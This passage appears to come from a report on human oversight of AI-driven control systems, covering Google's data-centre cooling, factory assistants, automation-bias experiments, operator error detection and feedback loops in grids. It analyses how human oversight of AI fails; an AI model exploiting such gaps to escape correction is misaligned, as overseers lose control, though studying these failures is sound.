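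### From advice to direct control at Google

Google's data centres are an unusually clear example of the move from acting to supervising, because the company published an account of each stage. Pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove the heat that the servers produce, and the best settings for this equipment depend on the weather, the workload and each other. Google and its AI company DeepMind trained neural networks on past sensor data to predict how efficient a data centre would be under different settings. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could avoid recommending settings that would break the operating limits.

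Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, reported that the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40% in tests at a live data centre. They also reported a 15% cut in the overhead part of power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. In a hypothetical data centre with a PUE of 1.10, a 15% cut would reduce the overhead from 0.10 to 0.085, and total energy use by about 1.4%. That is still a lot of electricity for a large company, but much less than the headline figure of 40% might suggest.

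At this stage, operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. They also learned from the recommendations, for instance that spreading the cooling load across more equipment was better. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found the work took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without that work, and Google let the AI control cooling directly in several data centres.

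| | Recommendations, 2016 | Direct control, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of settings | Software proposes, operators vet | Software chooses every five minutes |
| Carrying out | Operators | Local control system, after a safety check |
| Operators' main influence | Each individual change | Safety limits, supervision and the power to switch the AI off |
| Reported saving | 40% of cooling energy in tests | About 30% on average |

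The drop from 40% to 30% does not show that direct control worked less well, because the 2018 figure measures the energy needed for each unit of cooling against a historical baseline, and Google had narrowed the software's range of settings for safety. The improvement rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months, which Gamble and Gao attribute to additional training data. All of these figures come from Google. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that a later paper criticised the 40% claim because nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced it.

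Google described eight safeguards. The software estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence. It checked the rest against limits set by the operators, and the local control system checked them again against its own limits. The system monitored itself continuously for violations and, if it found one, switched smoothly to a neutral state to avoid sudden changes. The cloud software stayed in constant communication with the equipment, and conventional control rules remained available as a backup. Operators could override the AI at any time.

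The backup rules matter for Bainbridge's argument because they remove much of the need for manual skill in an emergency. When an operator switched off the AI, ordinary automation took over the pumps and chillers. Operators still needed to understand the plant well enough to set sensible limits and recognise when to leave AI mode, but their daily work now gave them less practice in choosing settings.

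Operators can also find it harder to recognise a bad action when the software finds methods they would not have tried. Dan Fuenffinger, one of Google's operators, said it was "amazing" to see the software learn to use winter weather to make colder water than usual. An action that surprises an operator may be an improvement or the start of a fault. The separate safety limits help because they apply whether or not the operator understands the method.

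### Data-centre cooling in 2025 and 2026

Other companies have been slower to give software this much control. Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) asked data-centre operators which decisions they would allow a properly trained AI to make. Of 613 respondents, 71% would let it analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms. Only 31% would let it control equipment, for example by adjusting cooling settings within a fixed range. Just 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment, and 9% would not allow any of the listed uses.

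A year earlier, 35% had been willing to let AI control equipment, but with samples of about 600, a fall of four percentage points could easily be chance. The question was also about what people would permit, which may differ from what they already use, and it did not specify the type of AI. Uptime Institute thinks many respondents based their views on reports about consumer chatbots. Even so, eight years after Google described its direct control, most respondents preferred AI that advises them. Uptime also reported that some of the most advanced pilots came from cloud companies and from colocation firms, which rent data-centre space to others. These companies publish their efficiency figures and can copy a successful project across many sites.

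Public evidence on learned control of cooling in working buildings is limited. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 report of 14–21% energy savings from a reinforcement-learning agent in a production data centre. The agent learned from recorded data, which avoids risky experiments on live equipment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) bases its case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling on two live experiments in commercial buildings. It excludes Google's system because no public primary source confirms that reinforcement learning controlled it. Gamble and Gao describe a different method for that system, in which networks predict the results of possible actions and a program selects among them. The operator's position is similar under both methods, since each system learned its behaviour from data.

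*LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a test environment for liquid cooling, describes how to give an agent direct control gradually. Developers first train the agent in simulation and build rules that stop it from breaking temperature or power limits. They then test it with real hardware. After that, the agent runs in a "shadow mode", where it receives live data and calculates actions, but the software only records them. Operators compare these actions with what the existing controls did before the agent starts to control equipment.

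Shadow mode lets operators learn how an agent tends to behave before they have to supervise it. However, the agent's actions never reach the equipment, so operators do not see what those actions would have caused. A setting that looks sensible in the log might cause trouble an hour later.

### Self-optimising factories

On a production line, the move to supervision can change manual work as well as mental work. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues, 2022) studied plans for a learned assistant at REHAU, a plastics manufacturer. Part of the production line melts plastic and presses it into shape. The product needs the right pressure to come out with the correct dimensions, and the pressure depends on eight adjustable settings whose effects are hard to predict.

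As the agent improved and people came to trust it, it could do one of four jobs. It could predict the quality that an operator's chosen settings would produce, suggest better settings, apply one set and ask the operator to confirm it, or adjust the machine automatically. In the last two, operators no longer have to work out a solution, but they still make physical adjustments and are responsible for supervising the line. That supervision depends on understanding the machine, and these operators have lost much of the work that builds that understanding.

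The interviews suggest this would affect colleagues as well. REHAU's director of smart factory expected that as the agent became more autonomous, operators would ask for fewer explanations and process engineers would need more. When something went wrong, operators would know less about what the agent had set and why, so the engineers would have to find out another way. Experienced operators would probably ignore the agent and rely on their own knowledge. New operators were likely to welcome it, partly because they could consult it without disturbing a colleague.

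That could help a company that is losing experienced staff to retirement. It could also produce operators who have always had the assistant and never learned to manage without it, the problem Bainbridge expected in later generations. The study cannot show which will happen, because the interviews took place before anyone had built the agent. After a pilot interview with the director, the researchers spoke to four employees. Two were former operators, but none held the job at the time.

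In *Human-oriented Design of a Cognitive Control Unit for Self-Optimizing Robotic Assembly Cells*, Susanto, Mayer and colleagues used a simulated robot that plans its own assembly sequence to test whether people can follow what such a machine is doing. In the first experiment, 50 people watched it build shapes from LEGO bricks and predicted where it would place the next one. The least human-like version of the robot could choose any physically possible sequence. The most human-like version followed patterns that people use, such as placing bricks next to each other and finishing one layer before starting another.

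Participants predicted the most human-like version fastest and reported the lowest workload with it. They were right 96.7% of the time. In a second experiment with 60 people, the same version again led to the fastest predictions, for LEGO and for a carburettor, a real engine part. This supports Bainbridge's advice to make automation work in ways people can follow. However, the experiments measured only how well people predict normal behaviour. An operator also has to notice abnormal behaviour and know what to do about it.

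### What practitioners want from operators

People who build self-adaptive systems generally want operators to supervise rather than approve every change, according to *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation*, which draws on a survey of 113 practitioners from companies around the world. In the paper's summary, the purpose of this supervision is to keep the system trustworthy and prevent others from misusing or abandoning it.

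This preference deserves some caution. The respondents held various roles in software engineering, so they may have more experience building such systems than monitoring them. The researchers also turned written comments into guidelines during working sessions with 20 participants at an academic symposium. When practitioners named missed opportunities for self-adaptation, the researchers counted ten mentions of autonomous operation and five of human involvement, four of which concerned personalisation. The survey is good evidence that constant human approval is inconvenient for companies, but it provides little evidence about whether operators can do the job that remains.

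### Evidence on lost skill

Bainbridge's claim that unused skills fade is plausible, but the plant studies she cites compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones, so they show only that practice makes a difference. To show that automation causes people to lose a skill they already had, researchers need to measure their unaided performance before and after they work with automation.

A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined how well endoscopists, doctors who inspect the digestive tract with a camera, work without AI after regular exposure to it. Their situation resembles that of an operator who has to take over when an agent is unavailable.

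The study is observational and compares doctors' unaided performance before and after exposure to AI. This design can show whether performance changed under real working conditions, and by how much, but it cannot establish on its own that AI caused the change. Patients may differ between the two periods, staff may leave or become busier, and doctors may choose to work without AI on particular kinds of cases. A decline might also reflect lower concentration or motivation rather than a loss of skill.

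Suppose, as an invented example, that power grid operators solve 80 of 100 simulated overloads without help in the year before an agent is introduced, and 70 of 100 in the year after. The decline is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 22 points to a rise of about 2, so chance could explain it. With 400 exercises in each year and the same success rates, the interval would run from a fall of about 16 points to a fall of about 4. Chance would then be an unlikely explanation, but the second year's exercises might have been harder.

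The company could check this by giving the same exercises to control rooms that do not yet have the agent. If their success rate fell from 80% to 76%, the agent's arrival would account for 6 of the 10 points, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Choosing at random which control rooms get the agent first would make that assumption safer. The comparison also needs more data, because even with 400 exercises for each group in each year, the estimate of 6 points would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

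### When supervision improves the job

Some operators have good reasons to welcome automation. Google's operators asked for it, and REHAU planned its assistant partly because its operators already had a substantial workload. An operator who no longer had to make routine adjustments could spend more time on unusual problems. The flight research that Bainbridge reviewed partly supports this. With the autopilot on, pilots reported planning in less depth in an abnormal environment, but planning more during emergencies with the aircraft itself, possibly because the autopilot freed them to think.

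Mussi and colleagues argue that people's motivation to work with AI depends on meaningful tasks, autonomy and timely feedback. For a grid operator, a meaningful task might be planning tomorrow's maintenance with the agent's forecasts, rather than clicking "accept" on 50 routine proposals. Autonomy would include the freedom to try a different remedy. With timely feedback, the operator would see the result of each decision soon enough to learn from it.

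Preliminary results from 1979 by Ekkers and colleagues, which Bainbridge summarises, offer some support. They correlated features of control systems with operators' health and sense of achievement. Operators felt a greater sense of achievement when they had a controllable process, a good interface and varied activities, whether the control was manual or came from adequate automation. Complex processes were associated with less stress, so simplifying a job does not necessarily make it healthier. These are correlations, and healthier or more satisfied people may have ended up in the better jobs.

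Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, turns similar ideas into advice for designers. People should be able to see what they and the AI each contributed, vary how they do a task, and develop new skills through it. They should also be able to take detailed control of one part of a process temporarily without shutting down the rest. Researchers checked the original version of these rules of thumb against 306 problems from 13 workplaces and projects, only one of which involved AI.

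Operators could use the option of temporary control for the regular manual practice that Bainbridge proposed. An operator who runs the cooling for an hour each shift will probably use more energy than the agent would, so managers who judge the control room only by its energy bill will be tempted to stop the practice. Operators may object just as strongly to leaving the agent in control all the time. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

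Timely feedback is hard to provide because operators can see how a recommendation turns out only if they accept it. The company can estimate what a rejected action would have done by running it in a simulator after the shift. Without such a review, operators could reject good advice for years with no way of learning that they were wrong.

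## How well do operators catch wrong recommendations?

In the power-line case, the operator could have rejected the recommendation that led to the outage. Requiring approval protects customers only if operators reject bad recommendations much more often than good ones. In experiments, professionals catch some bad advice, but how much they catch varies widely. In one experiment with mammograms, even very experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases where an AI gave them wrong advice.

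### Average performance and error detection

Companies often judge a person and an AI together by how often they get the right result. This rate can be high even if the person rarely notices the AI's mistakes, because a reliable AI makes few of them.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are good and 50 are bad. One operator accepts them all and gets 950 good results. Another rejects 20 of the bad ones and replaces each with an action that works, but also rejects 19 good ones and replaces each with an action that fails. That operator gets 951 good results. Their success rates are almost identical, although the second operator caught 40% of the agent's errors and the first caught none.

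Accountability depends mainly on the share of wrong recommendations that operators catch. After an outage, an investigator has to judge whether the operator should have caught one particular bad recommendation. If trained operators catch 90% of such errors in the time available, accepting this one may point to carelessness, but if they catch only 10%, accepting it is very weak evidence of carelessness.

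Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe three increasingly demanding ways oversight can work. In "handover", a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In "error detection", the person must identify bad behaviour and decide whether to override it. In "synergy", the person must correct the AI when it is wrong and trust it when it is right, so that together they can outperform either alone. Gaube and colleagues also say that overseers can miss inaccurate outputs or fail to intervene effectively, citing work that includes a 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone.

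### Why people follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it. Complacency is the related problem of monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies of both in aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their work as attributing both problems to how people divide their attention. An operator with several urgent tasks tends to give less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling.

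The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two kinds of error: acting on a system's incorrect advice, and overlooking problems that the system fails to flag. The operator in the power-line case made the first kind of error by accepting the switching action. An operator who missed an overload because the agent raised no alarm would make the second. An approval step cannot catch the second kind, because there is no recommendation to reject.

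The same report also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions marked as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. In a control room, accepting a recommendation may take one click, while rejecting it means finding another remedy before the line disconnects.

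Operators also need situational awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing and what is likely to happen next. An operator who has been following the grid may remember that a neighbouring line is already heavily loaded, but one who hasn't must judge the agent's proposal from the data on screen, which may be the same data the agent used. If that data gives the wrong limit for a line, the proposal and the operator's check can both be wrong.

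Management can make all of this worse. Gaube and colleagues give the example of productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

### The effect of rare errors

A more reliable agent can make each remaining error harder to catch. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people collect evidence until they have enough to justify intervening. In the standard mathematical model of such tasks, errors are harder to catch when they are rare.

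Suppose that each recommendation gives the operator a certain level of suspicion, x. For good recommendations, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For bad ones, the mean is d′, so a larger d′ means that the operator is better at telling them apart. The operator rejects a recommendation if x is above a threshold c. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, then

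share of bad recommendations caught = 1 − Φ(c − d′)

share of good recommendations rejected = 1 − Φ(c)

A high threshold lets more errors through, and a low one blocks more good advice. Let p be the share of recommendations that are bad, and let K be the cost of accepting a bad one divided by the cost of rejecting a good one. The threshold with the lowest average cost is

c = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p) / (pK)] / d′

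The following table uses this threshold for an operator with d′ = 2.

| Agent's recommendations that are good | Cost of accepting a bad one | Bad ones caught | Good ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Same as rejecting a good one | 32% | 0.7% |
| 99% | Same as rejecting a good one | 10% | 0.05% |
| 95% | Ten times as high | 75% | 9% |
| 99% | Ten times as high | 44% | 1.6% |

The operator is equally perceptive in all four rows. If accepting a wrong recommendation is as bad as rejecting a correct one, an operator who follows the best policy will miss, on average, about two thirds of the errors of a 95% reliable agent and nine tenths of those of a 99% reliable one. A company that wants its operators to catch more errors has to accept that they will also reject more correct recommendations.

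In the last row, 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are bad, and the operator catches about 4 of them. The operator also rejects about 16 good ones, so roughly four out of five rejections are mistakes. A manager who reviews only the rejections may conclude that the operator is too suspicious, even though the costs justify exactly that level of suspicion.

Real operators do not calculate thresholds, and they may get worse at spotting errors when they see few of them. The model leaves out this decline, so its results may be too optimistic for very reliable agents.

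### A simulated formaldehyde plant

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) ran one of the most detailed experiments on advice from a learned agent in a control room, reported in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. They simulated a chemical plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, and asked 47 chemical engineering graduate students to handle faults in it. The students knew something about process control but were not operators.

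Both groups had alarm lists and written procedures on screen. One group also had a panel of AI suggestions, which named the likely cause of a problem, sometimes before the alarm, and listed the steps to take. An influence diagram, a probability model built from expert knowledge, identified the fault and selected the procedure. If a step required an exact setting, such as how far to open a valve, a reinforcement-learning agent trained for that fault supplied it. As a safeguard, the panel showed only a range if the agent's setting fell outside the influence diagram's limits for a reasonable value.

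Participants worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each:

- The automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed, and participants had to adjust the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed. Participants had to switch to a backup that started slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
- A temperature controller failed in the heat recovery section, and adjusting the cooling water did not solve the problem. Participants had to call a supervisor, who sent a field operator, and keep the reactor from overheating while alarms accumulated.

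The researchers recorded what participants did, where they looked, their pulse and skin conductance, and their answers to questionnaires.

| Measure | Group with AI suggestions, compared with the other group |
|---|---|
| Reaction and recovery times | Shorter |
| Accuracy against the standard procedure | Higher |
| Number of alarms | Lower |
| Severity of the final outcome | Nearly the same |
| Reported workload | Lower |
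| Situational awareness | Lower in the detailed results, higher in the abstract and conclusion |

The contradiction about situational awareness matters because operators need that awareness to judge advice. The detailed results deserve more weight because both awareness scores were lower in the group with AI, and the paper's discussion repeats this finding. Participants who followed the agent's numbers more closely tended to score higher on one of the two measures, which is compatible with a lower average for the whole group. They may have followed the suggestions more closely because they understood the plant better and found the suggestions easier to carry out.

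The measures of stress were also inconsistent. The group with AI had a lower pulse, which the researchers interpreted as a possible sign of less stress, but higher skin conductance, which usually accompanies arousal.

Participants showed signs of over-reliance on the AI. Eye tracking showed that those with the AI panel looked more at its suggestions than at the written procedures, and some followed the suggestions exclusively. Participants with the least industry experience tended to do this, while more experienced ones preferred the procedures. The AI's advantage also shrank when alarms accumulated in the third scenario, as the group with AI became less accurate and reported a higher workload.

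The experiment by Abbas and colleagues did not test whether people can catch wrong advice, because it treated the agent's suggestions as ideal and counted departures from them as errors. A participant who distrusted a suggestion and checked it first could therefore score worse for being careful. The experiment shows that good advice can make people faster while they understand less of what is happening, which would be dangerous if the advice were wrong.

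The small sample also makes the results uncertain. The paper gives the group sizes as 23 and 25, which add up to 48 instead of 47.

### Professionals given wrong advice

To measure error detection directly, researchers have to deliberately give people wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 40 mammograms, each with a suggestion from an AI, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

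Experienced radiologists caught far more of the wrong recommendations than inexperienced ones did, but they still missed many. The recommendations were wrong in 30% of the cases, so the radiologists had more chances to become suspicious than an operator would have with a reliable agent.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower figure for medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They made 560 assessments with AI advice. In 67 of these, the advice led them to move their estimate across a 25% threshold. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

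The researchers report automation bias in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, but the 560 include assessments where the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong in a quarter of them, for instance, the experts would have abandoned a correct judgement in 38 of the 140 cases where it was wrong, or 27%. Under time pressure, the 7% rate stayed about the same but the resulting errors were larger. The researchers had too little data for a formal statistical test of this.

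The two experiments also differed in procedure. The tissue experts made their own estimate before they saw the AI's advice, which may have made them more inclined to defend it. A grid company could ask operators to write down their preferred remedy before the agent shows its own. In the power-line case, this would take part of the 8 minutes.

People can also be too sceptical. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. The public followed incorrect advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The 9.0% is 143 of all 1,592 members of the public in the sample, so the rate among those who received incorrect advice may have been higher. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems that the AI does not flag.

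*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a wider review, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had little reason to check the AI carefully. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. But wrong suggestions severely affected the radiologists, who were also experts doing familiar work, so a company cannot assume that hiring experienced operators will prevent automation bias.

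### Explanations, confidence and training

Explaining recommendations could improve people's average performance without helping them catch errors. In a 2024 experiment on choosing job applicants, which Gaube and colleagues cite, Julia Cecil and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect advice. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and others, physicians who were not specialists in reading X-rays benefited from explained advice when it was correct.

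One reason may be that an explanation can make bad advice more persuasive. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible. A prediction that operators can check is probably more useful to them than a general account of the agent's reasoning. In the power-line case, the agent could have displayed the predicted load on each neighbouring line after the switching. If the predicted load on the second line was close to its limit, the operator would have known to check that line.

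Another approach, called selective prediction, is for the AI to withhold predictions when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment with clinicians in which this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, where a clinician misses a condition that is present. The two effects need separate attention because a missed condition can do more harm than a false alarm. Power grid operators could similarly take an agent's silence to mean that nothing is wrong, so a visible low-confidence warning may be safer than showing nothing.

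The evidence that training helps is mostly indirect. Very experienced radiologists did better than inexperienced ones, and cadets did better than the public, but these groups differ in more than their training. Gaube and colleagues recommend training that directs attention to the relevant cues, along with feedback on past decisions.

A company could plant bad recommendations in simulator exercises to give operators practice with errors they rarely see at work and to measure what share they catch. It would have to pool results from many exercises to estimate this rate precisely. If an operator catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 36% to 81%.

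### Showing several options at once

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI" in 2023 as an alternative to recommendations that people can only accept or reject. The software gives evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the person. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, which the Dutch grid operator TenneT uses to plan for overloads, as an application of this idea.

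*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version of the tool, which covers a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine substations whose connections operators can change. In the evening, the software uses forecasts to calculate the flows for every relevant configuration in each period of the next day. It keeps configurations that stay within the limits, favouring those that do so for a long time, and combines them into plans for the whole day. To find good plans, it repeatedly changes how much weight it gives to goals such as low line loading and few switching actions. It then groups similar plans and selects about 20 to 30 for the operator.

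The operator sees a table with the highest line loading in each period, the number of substations to change, and how far the grid departs from its usual layout. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds. The software relies on calculation and search and uses no learned agent.

Giving operators several plans could help them catch errors because they can reject one without having to devise a replacement from scratch. Comparing plans may also show that one is unusually risky. But every plan depends on the same forecasts and grid model, so a mistake in either can affect all of them.

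The operator also cannot choose a plan that the software never found. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) developed a method that finds every best trade-off among the configurations it considers. They compared it with a faster search that imitates evolution, using data from TenneT's grid. The exact method found plans that the evolutionary search missed, with few switching actions and no overloads. They did not test GridOptions itself, but with any incomplete search, an operator could pick the best plan on the screen and still miss a better one.

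Groeneveld and colleagues also warn that their simplified flow calculation cannot by itself confirm that a plan is safe, because it does not check factors such as voltage and stability. GridOptions partly addresses this by running its selected plans through the more detailed simulator that TenneT already uses in operations.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues do not report testing how the display affects operators. They say the tool still needs a way to show how uncertain its results are, and they suggest letting operators enter their own plans for comparison and alerting them when the tool recommends an action they have not seen before. A useful experiment would be to put the same faulty plan in two displays, one with a single recommendation and one with several options, and count how often operators reject it.

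Operators can also help remove bad recommendations before they reach the control room. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed grid configurations to operators and asked whether they would use them and, if not, why. The researchers then turned the answers into rules for the software. These rules save operators from repeatedly rejecting the same kind of bad plan under pressure, but they only cover faults that operators recognise.

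### Conditions for effective oversight

Gaube and colleagues list five preconditions for oversight, three for monitoring and two for intervening. All five apply to the power-line case.

| Condition | What the operator needs |
|---|---|
| Information is available | The expected load on the second line, early enough to use |
| The person can detect it | A display that makes this load stand out from other alarms |
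| The person interprets it correctly | Enough knowledge of the grid to see that the load is dangerous |
| The person is able to act | Authority to reject the plan, and the skill and willingness to do so |
| An intervention is feasible | Another remedy that works before the first line disconnects |

A bad recommendation can go through if any one of these five conditions fails. If each condition held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59%. A company with excellent operators could still have weak oversight because the screen shows the second line's load too late.

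The framework came out of a 2025 seminar, and its developers applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight and might each rely on the other. This suggests that the framework can help a company find gaps in its plans, but it does not show that using the framework prevents more harm. Gaube and colleagues regard evaluating oversight as an open problem.

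They also argue that one person watching in real time is often not enough. Developers should look for patterns across many decisions, and compliance staff should check that the system meets legal and contractual requirements. If an agent's share of good recommendations falls from 97% to 92%, an operator who sees 20 in a shift would expect one or two bad ones instead of none or one. That change is too small to notice in a single shift, but it would be clear in the records of several thousand decisions.

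## What changes when the system keeps learning in service?

Operators learn how far to trust an agent by seeing how its recommendations turn out. After a few hundred overloads, an operator knows roughly when the power-line agent does well and when its proposals need a closer look. But this knowledge applies to one version of the agent. If the developer retrains it overnight, some of what the operator has learned may no longer be true, even though the screen will look the same.

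### Settings, decision rules and goals

Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, use a thermostat to explain the difference between acting on a rule and changing it. An ordinary thermostat turns on the furnace when the room gets cold, so its output changes all day while its rule stays the same. A "smart" thermostat may also use past temperatures to adjust its rule, so that it heats more aggressively in winter. The household could also change the goal from keeping a steady temperature to saving money.

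All of these changes can happen on a power grid.

| What changes | Power-line example | What the operator can still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | The load rises, so the agent proposes a different switching action | Past experience with the agent, because its rule is the same |
| Decision rule | Retraining gives the agent a new policy, so the same load leads to a different proposal | Knowledge of the grid and of the agent's goals |
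| Goals | The company makes costly changes to power stations count for more in the reward | Knowledge of the grid, until someone explains the new goals |

A new goal may not take effect right away. Software that searches for a plan each time will use the new priorities immediately. A learned agent keeps the policy it learned from the old reward until the developer retrains it. An operator who hears about new priorities in March may see no difference until an update in April.

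Retraining can raise an agent's average performance and still make it worse in some conditions. Suppose last month's agent gave good recommendations 95% of the time, whatever the weather. The new version does so 98% of the time in ordinary weather but only 78% of the time in storms. If a tenth of cases occur in storms, the new average is 96%. The developer can truthfully report an improvement, but an operator who has learned to trust the agent in storms will now get more than four times as many bad recommendations during storms.

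It can also be hard to tell why a version went wrong. Earlier versions of the agent collected the data that shaped the current policy, which in turn affects the data the next version will learn from. Lambert and colleagues note that the policy, the stored data and the environment are so intertwined that engineers struggle to trace a failure to any one of them. The environment also responds to the software. In their example, editors write more clickbait once a news recommender favours articles that attract clicks. On a grid, maintenance planners might schedule more work on busy lines because the agent has handled them so far.

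### When acceptances become training data

Every time an operator accepts or rejects a recommendation, the system records data that developers can use for training. But developers cannot tell from the log whether an operator accepted a recommendation after checking it and agreeing with it, because time ran out, or because of automation bias.

An invented example shows how this can strengthen a wrong recommendation. A common type of overload has two remedies, A and B. A is sound in 50% of cases. In the rest, it leaves a neighbouring line so heavily loaded that one more fault would cause an outage, but that fault usually doesn't occur, so nobody notices. B is sound in 75% of cases. Because of an error in the simulator, the agent starts with an estimate of 76% for A and 75% for B, so it recommends A.

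The agent recommends A 100 times a month. After each month, an update replaces its estimate for A with the share of those recommendations that operators accepted. Operators accept all the sound ones and catch some of the bad ones. If s is the share that are sound and c is the share of bad ones that operators catch, then

acceptance rate = 1 − c(1 − s)

In the first month, operators catch 40% of the bad recommendations. They accept 80 out of 100, and the estimate for A rises from 76% to 80%. The screen now shows higher confidence, so operators check less carefully and catch only 20% in the second month. The estimate rises to 90%, although A is as risky as before.

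If operators had caught every bad recommendation, the estimate would have fallen to 50% and the agent would have switched to B. To bring the estimate below 75%, they would have needed to catch more than half of the bad recommendations. Otherwise, the agent keeps recommending the worse remedy, and the company may take the rising acceptance rate as proof that the agent is improving.

The company can break this loop by training the agent on results instead of acceptances. Engineers could randomly pick 20 of the 80 recommendations operators accepted in the first month and check them against the measured loads. On average, they would find seven or eight bad ones. The company could also ask operators to mark whether they had checked a proposal, though a busy operator may also tick that box without thinking.

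*Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* raises the question of where human feedback should go in the software's knowledge. Preferences usually belong in the model of what the system should achieve, and observations in the model of its environment. A click on "accept" may be neither a preference nor an observation, so designers should be careful about storing it as a fact about the grid. Published measurements are hard to find, so it is unclear how often acceptances mislead agents in real control rooms.

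### Learning from each other

Leyli-abadi and colleagues want operators and AI to learn from each other, which they call co-learning. The AI would learn from operators' actions and feedback. Operators would learn more about the grid, the AI's abilities and limits, their own strengths and weaknesses, and how their decisions affect their colleagues' decisions. The software could help by "mirroring", or displaying patterns in an operator's own decisions. For example, a chart might show an operator that they reject nearly every plan involving more than two substations.

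If operators can modify a recommendation as well as accept or reject it, the modified plan is especially useful for training because it contains the operator's alternative, while a rejection alone shows only that something was wrong.

For now, co-learning is mostly an ambition. The researchers say that it still needs to be developed for GridOptions, TenneT's planning tool, and that making the feedback work smoothly needs more research. Co-learning also makes it harder for operators to learn an agent's limits, because those limits can change. In the example of remedies A and B, the agent learned from the operators, the operators responded to the agent, and both moved further in the wrong direction. A company could reduce this risk by freezing the agent for a few months while operators learn its limits, then explaining each update before it goes live.

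### Keeping people involved in how adaptation evolves

Elkhatib and Elhabbash (2021), in *If a System is Learning to Self-adapt, Who's Teaching?*, argue that the hardest problem in self-adaptation, harder than handling unexpected events, is keeping people in control of it as it becomes automated. In their view, people are still better at noticing when a model has overfitted, meaning it has learned quirks of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. People may also know things missing from the data, such as a strike at a factory, and they can consider ethics and equality, which are hard to measure. Some decisions, such as pronouncing a patient dead, are so grave that a person should make them.

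Their last reason is that people need to check regularly whether the system's goals are still valid. This is the most important reason for a self-optimising system, because an agent can pass every test against its reward even when the reward is out of date, and more testing against the same reward will not reveal the problem. For example, if a hospital opens beside a line that used to serve only warehouses, a reward that treats all customers alike may no longer reflect what the grid company wants.

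This short position paper reports no new experiments, and its claim that people are quicker to spot overfitting relies on older research. The argument about goals is stronger because it does not depend on people being better than software at finding patterns.

Boltz and colleagues seem to want people and systems that can react to change without formal approvals, but they also want a neutral auditor to check how the system behaves and evolves. In their emergency department, an ethics committee would do this. The two positions are compatible if people approve the kinds of change a system may make rather than each individual change. Audits then have to keep up with the updates. If the system is updated monthly, an auditor who visits once a year will see only one of the twelve versions in use.

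### What generative AI changes

Large language models make it harder to know what a given version will do. The survey *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* notes that these models can give different outputs for the same input. An investigator who restores the exact version that was running during an outage may therefore get a different recommendation than the one it gave at the time.

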